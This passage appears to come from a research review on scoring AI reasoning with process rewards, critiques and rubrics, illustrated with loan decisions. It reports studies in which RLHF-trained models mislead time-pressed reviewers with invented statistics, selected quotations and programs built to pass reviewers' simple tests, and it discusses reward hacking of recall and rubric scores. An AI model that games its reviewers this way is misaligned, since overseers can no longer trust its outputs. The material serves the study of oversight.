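*PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that answer questions by searching for documents. The researchers agreed with a model's labels on 84% of the steps in 50 traces. In an audit with a frontier model, kappa was 0.82 for steps that stated an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12, barely better than chance, for intermediate reasoning steps. The last figure is rough because only a tenth of the audited steps were of that type. The study attributes the low agreement to how subjective it is to decide whether a thought adds anything useful, and that would be at least as hard to decide in a loan file.

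### Written critiques as a reward

A label on a step can mark it as wrong but doesn't explain the error. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used written explanations to train judges, which are models that compare two responses, critique each and choose the better one. Like a loan decision, this task has only two possible verdicts, and a model can easily reach the right one for a bad reason. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one 7-billion-parameter judge.

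The training data came with critiques written by people. For each case, a separate model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the core arguments from the human critique and from the judge's, left out minor quibbles, and matched the two lists. *Precision* is the share of the judge's points that match a human point, and *recall* is the share of the human points that the judge found. The similarity score combines them:

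F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a loan officer makes three core points about a file and the model makes four, two of which match. Precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. With only one match, F1 would be 0.29. The reward has a threshold at 0.5:

- −1 if the output breaks the required format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but F1 is 0.5 or lower
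- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A wrong verdict receives no reward, however good the critique, because in the researchers' tests wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. When they removed this rule, accuracy fell on five of seven benchmarks, and the similarity scores levelled off or fell late in training. Removing the critique reward lowered accuracy modestly on all seven. On HelpSteer3, the largest source of human critiques, accuracy was 73.8% with the full reward and 71.3% without the critique part.

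The rule is harder to defend when the verdict treated as correct is a lender's past decision. If the lender wrongly refused an applicant, a model that correctly explains why she qualifies gets a reward of 0, while one that invents a reason for refusal gets at least 1.

The human critique seems to make the score reliable. On 49 hand-labeled examples, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct, compared with 86% when it matched core arguments against the human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. With Gemini, recall over all the human points was slightly more accurate, at 94%, but Wang, Wang and colleagues avoided it because it tended to cause reward hacking. A judge can raise its recall by listing more points, since recall doesn't penalize wrong ones.

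Few datasets contain written critiques, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the reward for cases that had none. They had to keep updating this model during training, because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. Using the critique reward where critiques existed and an outcome reward everywhere else worked worse than using outcome rewards throughout.

### Right verdicts for different reasons

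In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges give the same reasons as people. They used GPT-5 to break human explanations into separate points, each tied to specific evidence, and kept cases with three to seven points. A judge then listed its five most important reasons, and another model matched them one to one with the human points, so that a vague reason could not match several points. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons matched.

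In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the idea of playing in advance. People preferred response B and made four points:

- Response A left out the product's name.
- It used hashtags, which didn't suit an advertisement.
- It exceeded 100 characters.
- Response B left out the idea of playing in advance.

The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The larger model, o3, checked the length and identified the missing name and the missing idea, so it scored three out of four. The smaller model listed B's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", as strengths without checking whether the heading was true, and it scored zero.

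Across 19 models, the highest rationale consistency was only about 0.4. Models with similar accuracy could differ widely in consistency, and o3-mini's was almost 50% lower than o3's. The measurement seems fairly stable, since two quite different matching models gave nearly identical results.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this pattern deceptive alignment, a term that usually refers to a model that hides its real goals. Their evidence supports a milder claim, that the judges relied on superficial cues that happened to point to the right verdict. A low score also doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, because a valid point gets no credit if no human annotator made it. The advertisement example is more convincing than the averages, because anyone can check it by counting the characters.

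For training, they multiplied a score for the reasons by the outcome reward, so a wrong verdict again earns nothing. The score is average precision, which is higher when the judge lists its matching reasons first. With four human points, for example, a judge whose first and third reasons match scores (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42, and a judge whose first two match scores (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.50.

Rationale consistency fell under outcome-only training, but the combined reward raised it from 25% to 37%. On two benchmarks for judges, the combined reward also improved accuracy by 3 and 7 percentage points over outcome-only training. Even after this training, the judges missed most of the points that people made.

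### A fairness score for decisions about people

For their Fairness Reward Model, Hall and colleagues applied most of this pipeline to decisions about people. They began with 4,395 questions from BBQ, a test for social bias. Many of these describe two people but leave out the information needed to answer, so a reader may be tempted to fall back on a stereotype. Four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, wrote reasoning traces totaling 255,000 steps.

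GPT-4o-mini then labeled 201,500 of the steps as unbiased and 53,500 as biased. It agreed with human annotators 75% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. Its agreement with people was weak after correcting for chance. The average kappa was 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and a human annotator, compared with 0.61 between two annotators. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the full set, a labeler that always answered "unbiased" would have agreed with GPT-4o-mini 79% of the time. The three annotators were also among the paper's authors.

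Hall and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on these labels, using the cross-entropy loss. To decide a new case, a separate language model writes 32 traces, each ending in a decision. The average of a trace's step scores is its score s_k. A formula called softmax turns these scores into voting weights:

w_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

The decision with the largest total weight wins. The temperature τ controls how much fairness counts. A very high temperature gives every trace an equal vote, while a very low one gives nearly all the weight to the trace with the highest score.

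Suppose 20 traces rate a defendant as high risk and score 0.70 each, while 12 rate the defendant as low risk and score 0.93 each. In a plain vote, high risk wins by 20 to 12. At τ = 0.2, the value used in most of the experiments, each low-risk trace has 3.2 times the weight of a high-risk one, so low risk wins with 65% of the total weight. At τ = 0.8, the ratio is only 1.3, and high risk wins again.

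Hall and colleagues print two real traces about the same defendant, who had no prior charges. One cites the higher reoffending rates of the defendant's demographic group and concludes "high risk", with a score of 0.70. The other treats race, age and sex as neutral and concludes "low risk", with a score of 0.93. The traces also disagree about the facts. The fairer one describes the defendant as a juvenile with no current charge, and the other describes a 21-year-old facing a felony charge. The reward model scored the step about the juvenile at 0.90 because it had learned to detect stereotypes but not to check claims against the defendant's file.

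The researchers tested the same reward model on three kinds of decision, mostly with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model writing the traces:

- **Recidivism.** On the COMPAS dataset of US defendants, the gap in false positives between African American and white defendants fell by 25 to 75%, with no loss of accuracy.
- **Content moderation.** In decisions about whether online comments were toxic, gaps related to religion and sexual orientation shrank by up to 40%. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points.
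- **Job screening.** When the model inferred people's occupations from short biographies, gender gaps shrank by more than 20%.

Hall and colleagues measure the gap between groups by adding the difference in true positive rates to the difference in false positive rates. For comments mentioning Christians and Muslims, this gap was initially over 60 percentage points. The reward model lowered it by more than 10 points, but a large gap remained. A plain majority vote over 32 traces sometimes produced larger gaps than a single trace did. Instructing the model to be fair helped in some cases but greatly reduced accuracy.

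Step labels appear to have helped on content moderation, where a version trained on one label per trace had a gap more than 10 points larger. On COMPAS, that version did about as well. The method also helped Mistral-7B, a model from another family, though not on every measure. On COMPAS, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by more than 10% and its combined gap shrank, but its gap in true positive rates was larger than with a majority vote.

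These gains come only from choosing among finished traces, so a model that produces 32 biased traces will still make a biased decision. Hall and colleagues suggest using the scores as a training reward, but the labels mostly reflect explicit mentions of groups, so a policy trained this way could earn a high score by no longer mentioning race while still deciding by it. The loan decisions in which religion had an effect but was rarely a stated reason would already score well. The reward model's documentation lists high-stakes decisions as outside its intended use.

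### Finding clinical errors

Medicine provides a more detailed test of step scorers, because doctors can often agree on what counts as an error. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models insert 14 types of error into correct reasoning traces for medical exam questions and case reports. A program checked the changes, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted trace, and 113,910 labeled steps. In a blinded check, physicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of steps (kappa = 0.69).

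In one corrupted trace, the fifth step contains a made-up blood test result, and steps eight and nine use it again. The trace still ends with the correct diagnosis, a type of tumor called immature teratoma, so it would receive the full outcome reward.

The main score averages two F1 values, one for finding erroneous steps and one for recognizing correct steps. The best of 20 general and medical models prompted to check the steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 75.4%. A process reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on separate questions from the same benchmark, scored 86.6%. It found 75.7% of the erroneous steps and raised a false alarm in only 2% of the correct traces. But it was much better at some types of error than others:

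| How the trace was corrupted | Erroneous steps found |
|---|---|
| Changing a number | 97.5% |
| Dismissing alternatives | 96.8% |
| Adding a distracting detail | 95.5% |
| Removing a safety check | 68.8% |
| Replacing a medical fact | 67.2% |
| Deleting a step that later ones depend on | 53.4% |

Two of the three weakest results involve something missing from the trace. A scorer that goes through the steps one by one can compare a number with the patient's record, but it can detect a missing allergy check only if it can determine that the check was required. A loan trace with no step to check whether the stated income is real would pose the same problem. More examples of such omissions can help. Training data with missing safety checks raised the share of these errors found by 20 percentage points compared with other data of the same size, but also raised false alarms by 1.6 points.

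A single score can also obscure large differences in the kinds of errors models make. One prompted model, QwQ-32B, found 85.7% of the erroneous steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps in the same traces. Another, Meditron3-8B, accepted 96.4% of the correct steps but found only 9.7% of the errors. If these models supplied training rewards, QwQ-32B would penalize most steps, whether correct or not, while Meditron3-8B would let most errors through.

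The physicians' corrections to the labels improved the trained scorer. Without them, it found 6.6 percentage points fewer errors, and the share of correct traces with a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. The best mathematics scorer found only 31.7% of the erroneous clinical steps, although the medical scorer did reasonably well on mathematics. A lender would probably need labels from its own field too.

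All of these errors were inserted deliberately, and a model's natural mistakes may be harder to find. The trained scorer found 81% of the erroneous steps in traces based on expert writing and 69% in traces based on a model's writing, which suggests that it wasn't simply detecting machine-written text. In practice, though, it would have to score model-written traces.

A scorer also needs medical knowledge, and a model that relies on its memory can write a convincing but false critique. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a scorer to search medical texts before giving its verdict. Each training trace had only one label, for whether it contained an error. Using the scorer to help choose among up to 32 traces from a 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on a set of medical licensing questions by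 23.5%, in relative terms, over the model alone. Because the reward depended only on the scorer's verdict and the format of its output, a correct verdict could still come with a faulty critique.

Zheng and colleagues also used their scorer to choose an answer from 64 traces. Weighting each trace's vote by its score beat a plain majority vote in all six comparisons, by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points. Taking the answer from the highest-scoring trace did worse than the majority vote in five of the six.

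## What human reviewers get wrong when they judge reasoning

A reward model trained on human labels also learns the labelers' mistakes. Researchers have measured two that matter for automated decisions. Reviewers rate the same reasoning higher when the decision happens to turn out well, and they approve wrong answers that come with convincing arguments.

### Outcome bias

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each student rated the case twice, once with a successful operation and once with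 a fatal one, and the two versions were well apart in the list.

The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Almost half of the pairs received equal ratings, partly because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

A result can be fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer knows less than the decision maker did. In Baron and Hershey's study, the students knew everything the physician knew, so the result was no further evidence about the physician's thinking. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but they had rated successes higher by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

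In another experiment, participants gave the better decision the worse rating. They imagined a fellow student choosing a deck of cards for both of them, where a red card won $20 each. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. The student first chose the unknown deck and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, but a red card is a reason to stay. After two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again, and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

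Even the result of an option not taken can affect how people rate a decision. When a man accepted $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, participants rated his choice at 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 when told the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when told it would have won. Reviewers might react similarly if a simulation showed them that a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people after preregistering their main hypotheses. Each person read only one version and had to answer questions about the facts correctly, including the 8% death rate, before rating the decision. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most of these participants thought the outcome should count, but even the 44 who thought it should not gave higher ratings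 after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

A gap of 1.1 points on a seven-point scale could easily outweigh a real difference in reasoning. A loan approval that left out half of the applicant's debts could score higher than a careful one if the first loan was repaid and the second ended in default. The process reward would then depend on much of the same luck that makes outcome rewards noisy.

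Reviewers should therefore rate the reasoning before they learn the result. Telling them to ignore it is unlikely to be enough, since people who meant to ignore it were still influenced by it. Neither study included a group that never learned the outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both, but withholding the result would prevent either effect. Showing labelers the answer to a mathematics problem, as Lightman and colleagues did, is different because that answer follows from the problem and doesn't depend on luck.

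Reviewers sometimes already know the result, for example when a default prompted the review. Baron and Hershey suggest going through the decision again from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. The Colorado Division of Probation Services gives similar advice for case reviews in *Trust the process not the product* (2019). Some evidence supports this approach. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to the decision maker's intentions before the rating reduced the bias.

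### Holding people to account for their process

Scoring only a model's reasoning resembles what psychologists call *process accountability*, in which people expect to justify how they reached a judgment. Psychologists have compared this with *outcome accountability*, in which people answer only for how the judgment turned out.

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when the effects of the cues added up, but not when the cues interacted. De Langhe and colleagues explain that process accountability helps people analyze what each cue contributes, which works only if the contributions add up. It doesn't change how people judge a case by its resemblance to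 cases they remember.

Reviewers who mark a reasoning trace one step at a time could miss interactions between cues. A lending rule that adds two points of risk for each late payment and three for each €500 of debt is additive, so each cue can be judged separately. But if a short job history matters only for applicants without savings, the cues interact. A reviewer could accept both "her job history is short" and "she has no savings" without noticing that the first matters only because of the second.

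A forecasting tournament that ran for ten months in 2014 and 2015 tested the same question over a longer period. Its 1,850 participants estimated the probabilities of political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. After the same training, the organizers assigned people at random to one of three kinds of score:

- **Outcome.** The score depended only on accuracy.
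- **Process.** Half of the score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from trained raters, who judged how useful each written justification was and how well it applied the training.
- **Hybrid.** Accuracy and process counted equally.

The organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

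| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a justification that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The process group, whose members were rewarded for their justifications, made the least accurate forecasts but wrote the most persuasive justifications. The justifications did contain useful information, since readers who changed their forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and by about the same amount in every group. But the reward made the justifications more convincing without making the forecasts more accurate.

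The difference in accuracy was modest and, for individual forecasters, significant on only one of two measures, although it grew during the season. The tournament was also a good place to learn from results because its more than 130 questions all had clear answers. A lender's results arrive more slowly and are incomplete, so outcome accountability would probably help it less.

### Training against hurried reviewers

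A model can also learn to write more convincing justifications without making better decisions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this in two 7-billion-parameter models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model with a reward that imitates human ratings.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. In both tasks the researchers knew the correct result, but the main training runs did not use it as the reward. They used three substitutes for human judgment:

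- **Task-specific reward.** A reward model imitated people's ratings of answers and arguments from an earlier study.
- **General reward.** A reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two responses.
- **Programming reward.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, reviewers had written about 2.4 simple tests for each program, and this reward matched their verdicts almost as well as they matched each other's.

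The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, including teachers and editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. Readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

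| Reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, reviewers were wrong on 58.5% of two-choice questions, which is worse than chance. Reviewers tried at least as hard as before. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

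Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. For example, it would defend one option and then switch to the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported them with selected quotations or invented statistics, which led one reviewer to accept a wrong answer. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors reviewers looked for first. One of its programs passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

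### How training selects convincing errors

None of this requires the model to intend to deceive anyone. It can happen through ordinary selection:

1. The model writes several notes about a case, which differ by chance. Some are wrong, and some of the wrong ones include a made-up quotation from the file.
2. Reviewers with little time approve some of the wrong notes, and they approve more of those with a quotation.
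3. The reward model learns to give higher scores to notes with quotations.
4. The optimiser makes high-scoring notes more likely, whether or not the quotations are real.
5. The next batch contains more of the errors that reviewers miss and fewer of the errors that they catch.

Suppose reviewers approve 80% of correct notes, 30% of plain errors and 70% of errors with a made-up quotation. The advantage of each kind of note is its approval rate minus the group's average. At first, 20% of the notes are correct, 60% are plain errors and 20% are errors with a made-up quotation, so the average approval rate is 48%.

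| Kind of note | At first | After plain errors disappear | If the model never finds the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.32 | +0.05 | none written |
| Plain error | −0.18 | none left | −0.10 |
| Error with a made-up quotation | +0.22 | −0.05 | +0.30 |

The middle column is calculated by assuming equal numbers of the two remaining kinds, and the last by assuming three plain errors for every error with a quotation. Correct notes gain the most at first, but notes with made-up quotations gain too. Once the plain errors are gone, a correct note and a well-disguised error get nearly the same reward. If the model can't find the right answer, it can increase its reward only by disguising its errors.

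Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models with the true answer as the reward. The models became correct more often, and reviewers approved far fewer additional errors than after training with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading arguments. But the question-answering model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and many reviewers chose "not sure", because rewarding the true answer did not encourage good explanations.

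### How far the result carries

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. Neither reward model was given the passage, so neither could check an answer against it. The model in training was given only the first few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. This setup is close to the last column of the table above, where the model can raise its reward only by being more convincing. In the rerun, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

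They then repeated the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompt but went back to shortened passages and a reward model that couldn't see the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems to have depended partly on the older model or its prompt.

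*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend their design by saying that shortened inputs are common outside the largest laboratories. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The critics make the stronger case on the size of the effect in question answering. A developer would normally let the reward model see the evidence, and doing so made a large difference. However, they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing people would have found the remaining wrong answers. The programming result looks stronger. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this and a limit on program length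 explained most of the effect.

The critics also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another setup. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. The model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

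In lending, a reward model should be given the applicant's whole file. A score for politeness or readability, like the one Cheng and colleagues used for notes to applicants, misses the same kinds of errors as the reward models that weren't given the passage.

### How persuasive models have become

The models in these experiments were small, and newer ones are much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than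 the debaters did.

The AI systems were more persuasive mostly because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against them. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

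Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants also hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These participants were giving opinions on policy, not checking reasoning against a file, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. A loan officer with the documents at hand should do better. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that drop wouldn't protect a training run because reviewers give their scores immediately.

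### Helping reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so their results don't show how many errors a longer review would catch. Selecting and training reviewers is not enough by itself, since the researchers had already given candidates practice and dropped those who did badly or simply agreed with the model.

Access to the evidence is necessary, as the rerun with full passages showed for a reward model, but it may not be enough for people. The human readers had the full passage and still accepted arguments built on selected quotations. In lending, a note could link each claim to a line in the file, so a reviewer would quickly spot an invented savings account. Links would help less if the note cited true facts but left out half the debts, because the reviewer would have to search the file for what is missing.

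A limit on length might also help, because reviewers can check three claims in three minutes but not 37. The debate experiment supports this only indirectly. Shorter, slower messages made the AI systems less persuasive, but the experiment did not show whether false claims became easier to spot.

Another approach is to have a model help the reviewer by writing critiques, arguing the other side, dividing the task into smaller parts or generating tests. Wen, Zhong and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had tried most of these methods without checking whether they work on subtle, misleading errors. A method could help reviewers catch more ordinary mistakes on average but still fail on the errors that training selects for. A fair trial would use outputs from a model already trained on the reviewers' feedback, and compare how many wrong outputs the reviewers approve with and without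 assistance.

The programming reviewers could run the code, but this failed as a safeguard because they tended to write a few simple tests, and the model had learned to write programs that passed them. Similarly, a model could learn to satisfy a loan officer who always checks income and late payments. Choosing some of the checks at random for each file would make them harder to anticipate.

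## Rubrics applied by model judges

Loan officers can't read every note that a model writes during training, but experts can do most of their work in advance by writing a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria that an output should meet or avoid. A model judge then checks every output against the rubric. Each criterion is a narrower question than whether the reasoning is good, and anyone who doubts a score can see which criteria produced it.

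Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish fixed principles, which apply to every input, from rubrics for a single input. A principle such as "be honest" covers all loan files but gives a judge little to check. A judge can easily check a criterion such as "gives her debt payments as €2,400 a month", but it is useless for the next applicant, so someone has to write a new list for each case. Shan and Shao also point out that rubrics are ordinary text whose wording and format can affect the scores.

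### From criteria to a reward

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people trained in moral philosophy to write rubrics for 1,000 moral scenarios. Each criterion had to be objective, fit the case and check only one thing. A rubric needed at least 20 criteria, which together had to cover every important consideration without overlapping. The writer gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), excluding zero. A second expert then reviewed the rubric and could edit it or add criteria.

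In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the model judge receives the question, the response and all the criteria in one message. For each criterion, it writes a short explanation and answers true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the response must meet all of them, unless the parts are only examples. If a criterion describes a fault, the judge answers true when the fault is present.

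The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

R = [Σ w_k g_k (positive criteria) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (negative criteria)] / Σ |w_k| (all criteria)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge answers true and 0 if false. A response therefore earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the fault.

Take the loan file with €2,400 of monthly debt payments and an invented rubric with three criteria:

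- The note gives her debt payments as €2,400 a month (+3).
- It compares her debt payments with her pay (+2).
- It mentions savings or property that the file doesn't show (−3).

| Note | Debts correct | Compared with pay | Invented assets | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | yes | yes | no | (3 + 2 + 3) / 8 = 1.00 |
| Overlooks half the debts | no | yes | no | (0 + 2 + 3) / 8 = 0.63 |
| Correct debts, invented savings | yes | yes | yes | (3 + 2 + 0) / 8 = 0.63 |
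| Only thanks her for applying | no | no | no | (0 + 0 + 3) / 8 = 0.38 |

The last note earns 0.38 for avoiding a fault, although it contains no reasoning. This does little harm in training, because the optimiser compares notes about the same case and all of them can earn those points. A missing criterion is more serious. A note that reads "her payments are €2,400, or 60% of her pay, so I recommend approval" scores 1.00, because no criterion covers whether the recommendation follows from the facts.

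### Rubrics for moral reasoning

Moral dilemmas are a good test for rubrics because several conclusions may be defensible, which leaves no single answer to reward. In one *MoReBench* scenario, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force themselves to eat it. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The experts sorted their 23,018 criteria into five kinds:

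- identifying the relevant considerations (39%)
- explaining how the considerations weigh against each other (24%)
- helping the person to act (16%)
- reasoning clearly (13%)
- avoiding harmful or illegal advice (8%)

A rubric for reasoning should not favor one defensible conclusion over another. To test this, Chiu and colleagues asked one group of experts to argue for a randomly assigned conclusion in 30 cases, and another group to argue for the alternative. Strong arguments averaged 0.53 in the first group and 0.55 in the second, which is not a significant difference. But because the conclusions were assigned at random, the averages would probably be similar even if each rubric favored one conclusion. Comparing scores within each case would be a better test.

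The model judges were reasonably accurate. Two experts agreed well on whether responses met the criteria (kappa = 0.75). Chiu and colleagues compared the judges' marks with one expert's on 7,176 pairs of response and criterion, averaging F1 for "met" and "not met". The best judge, a version of GPT-5, scored 77% in its worst category and cost $156 to run. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 76% and cost $1.91, so they used it.

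They then scored the reasoning traces of 14 models, although for the closed models they had only summaries of the traces. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that relying on the tutor could stunt students' independent thinking and so hurt their tournament results. This difference in scores may be partly because a trace can satisfy a negative criterion without containing any reasoning about it.

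Length also affected scores, since a longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion. In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models have to write out more of their reasoning. When they corrected for length by dividing each score by the average length in thousands of characters, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

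The low scores for weighing considerations could mean that the models reason badly or that the criteria are too demanding. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue mainly for the second explanation. They had models write a rubric for each case, as the philosophers had, and a judge checked how much of the human rubric each model's rubric captured. Three frontier models captured 84 to 89%, compared with 68 to 72% when they answered the dilemmas in ordinary prose. Four small models captured 81 to 86%, compared with 53 to 58% in prose.

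This suggests the models can identify which considerations matter. But a model can list every consideration without reaching a decision, and Zhu and Lazar accept that organizing considerations into a sound answer is a separate ability.

They also checked 11,450 of the human criteria against *MoReBench*'s rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites for criteria that broke the rule, and another model reviewed them. This changed 44% of the criteria. Some of the original criteria combined two demands in one phrase, such as "suitable and humane". With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

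The rise shows how much scores depend on wording, but it doesn't show that the models reasoned well. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The gap between the best and worst models also shrank, from 11.7 to 7.6 points. Criteria that nearly every response meets are of little use for training, because a criterion that all rollouts meet has no effect on their advantages. But very specific criteria penalize good answers that use a different approach.

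Model-written rubrics might help fill gaps in human ones. On 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar found 2.26 times as many points made only by the models' rubrics as points made only by the human ones. Of these extra points, 816 of the models' and 102 of the humans' concerned connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, which the three-criterion loan rubric doesn't check. However, nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way, and a policy may be able to satisfy some of these through style alone. Zhu and Lazar also doubt that rubrics like these can test whether a recommendation fits the argument for it.

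### Scoring each step of a medical search

Instead of giving a whole response one rubric score, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, apply different criteria to different steps. Their model answers a medical question over several turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning, then either searches for evidence or gives its final answer. The criteria follow five tasks from evidence-based medicine:

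| Task | What the step should do | Where the criteria apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Turn the problem into a clear clinical question | First step |
| Acquire | Look for relevant evidence | Every search |
| Appraise | Assess whether the evidence is relevant and supports the claim | Steps that follow a successful search |
| Apply | Combine the evidence with the patient's details | Steps that follow a successful search |
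| Assess | Review the reasoning and the decision | Final answer |

A step can fall under several tasks. If the model reads its first search results and then searches again, the judge applies the criteria for Acquire, Appraise and Apply.

Clinicians helped design the first 26 criteria. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried these on 300 reasoning traces, merged criteria whose scores were closely correlated, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed those that almost all or almost no traces met. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits. Removing criteria that barely distinguish between traces keeps the reward informative, but it could also remove a check for a rare and serious mistake, since most traces would pass it.

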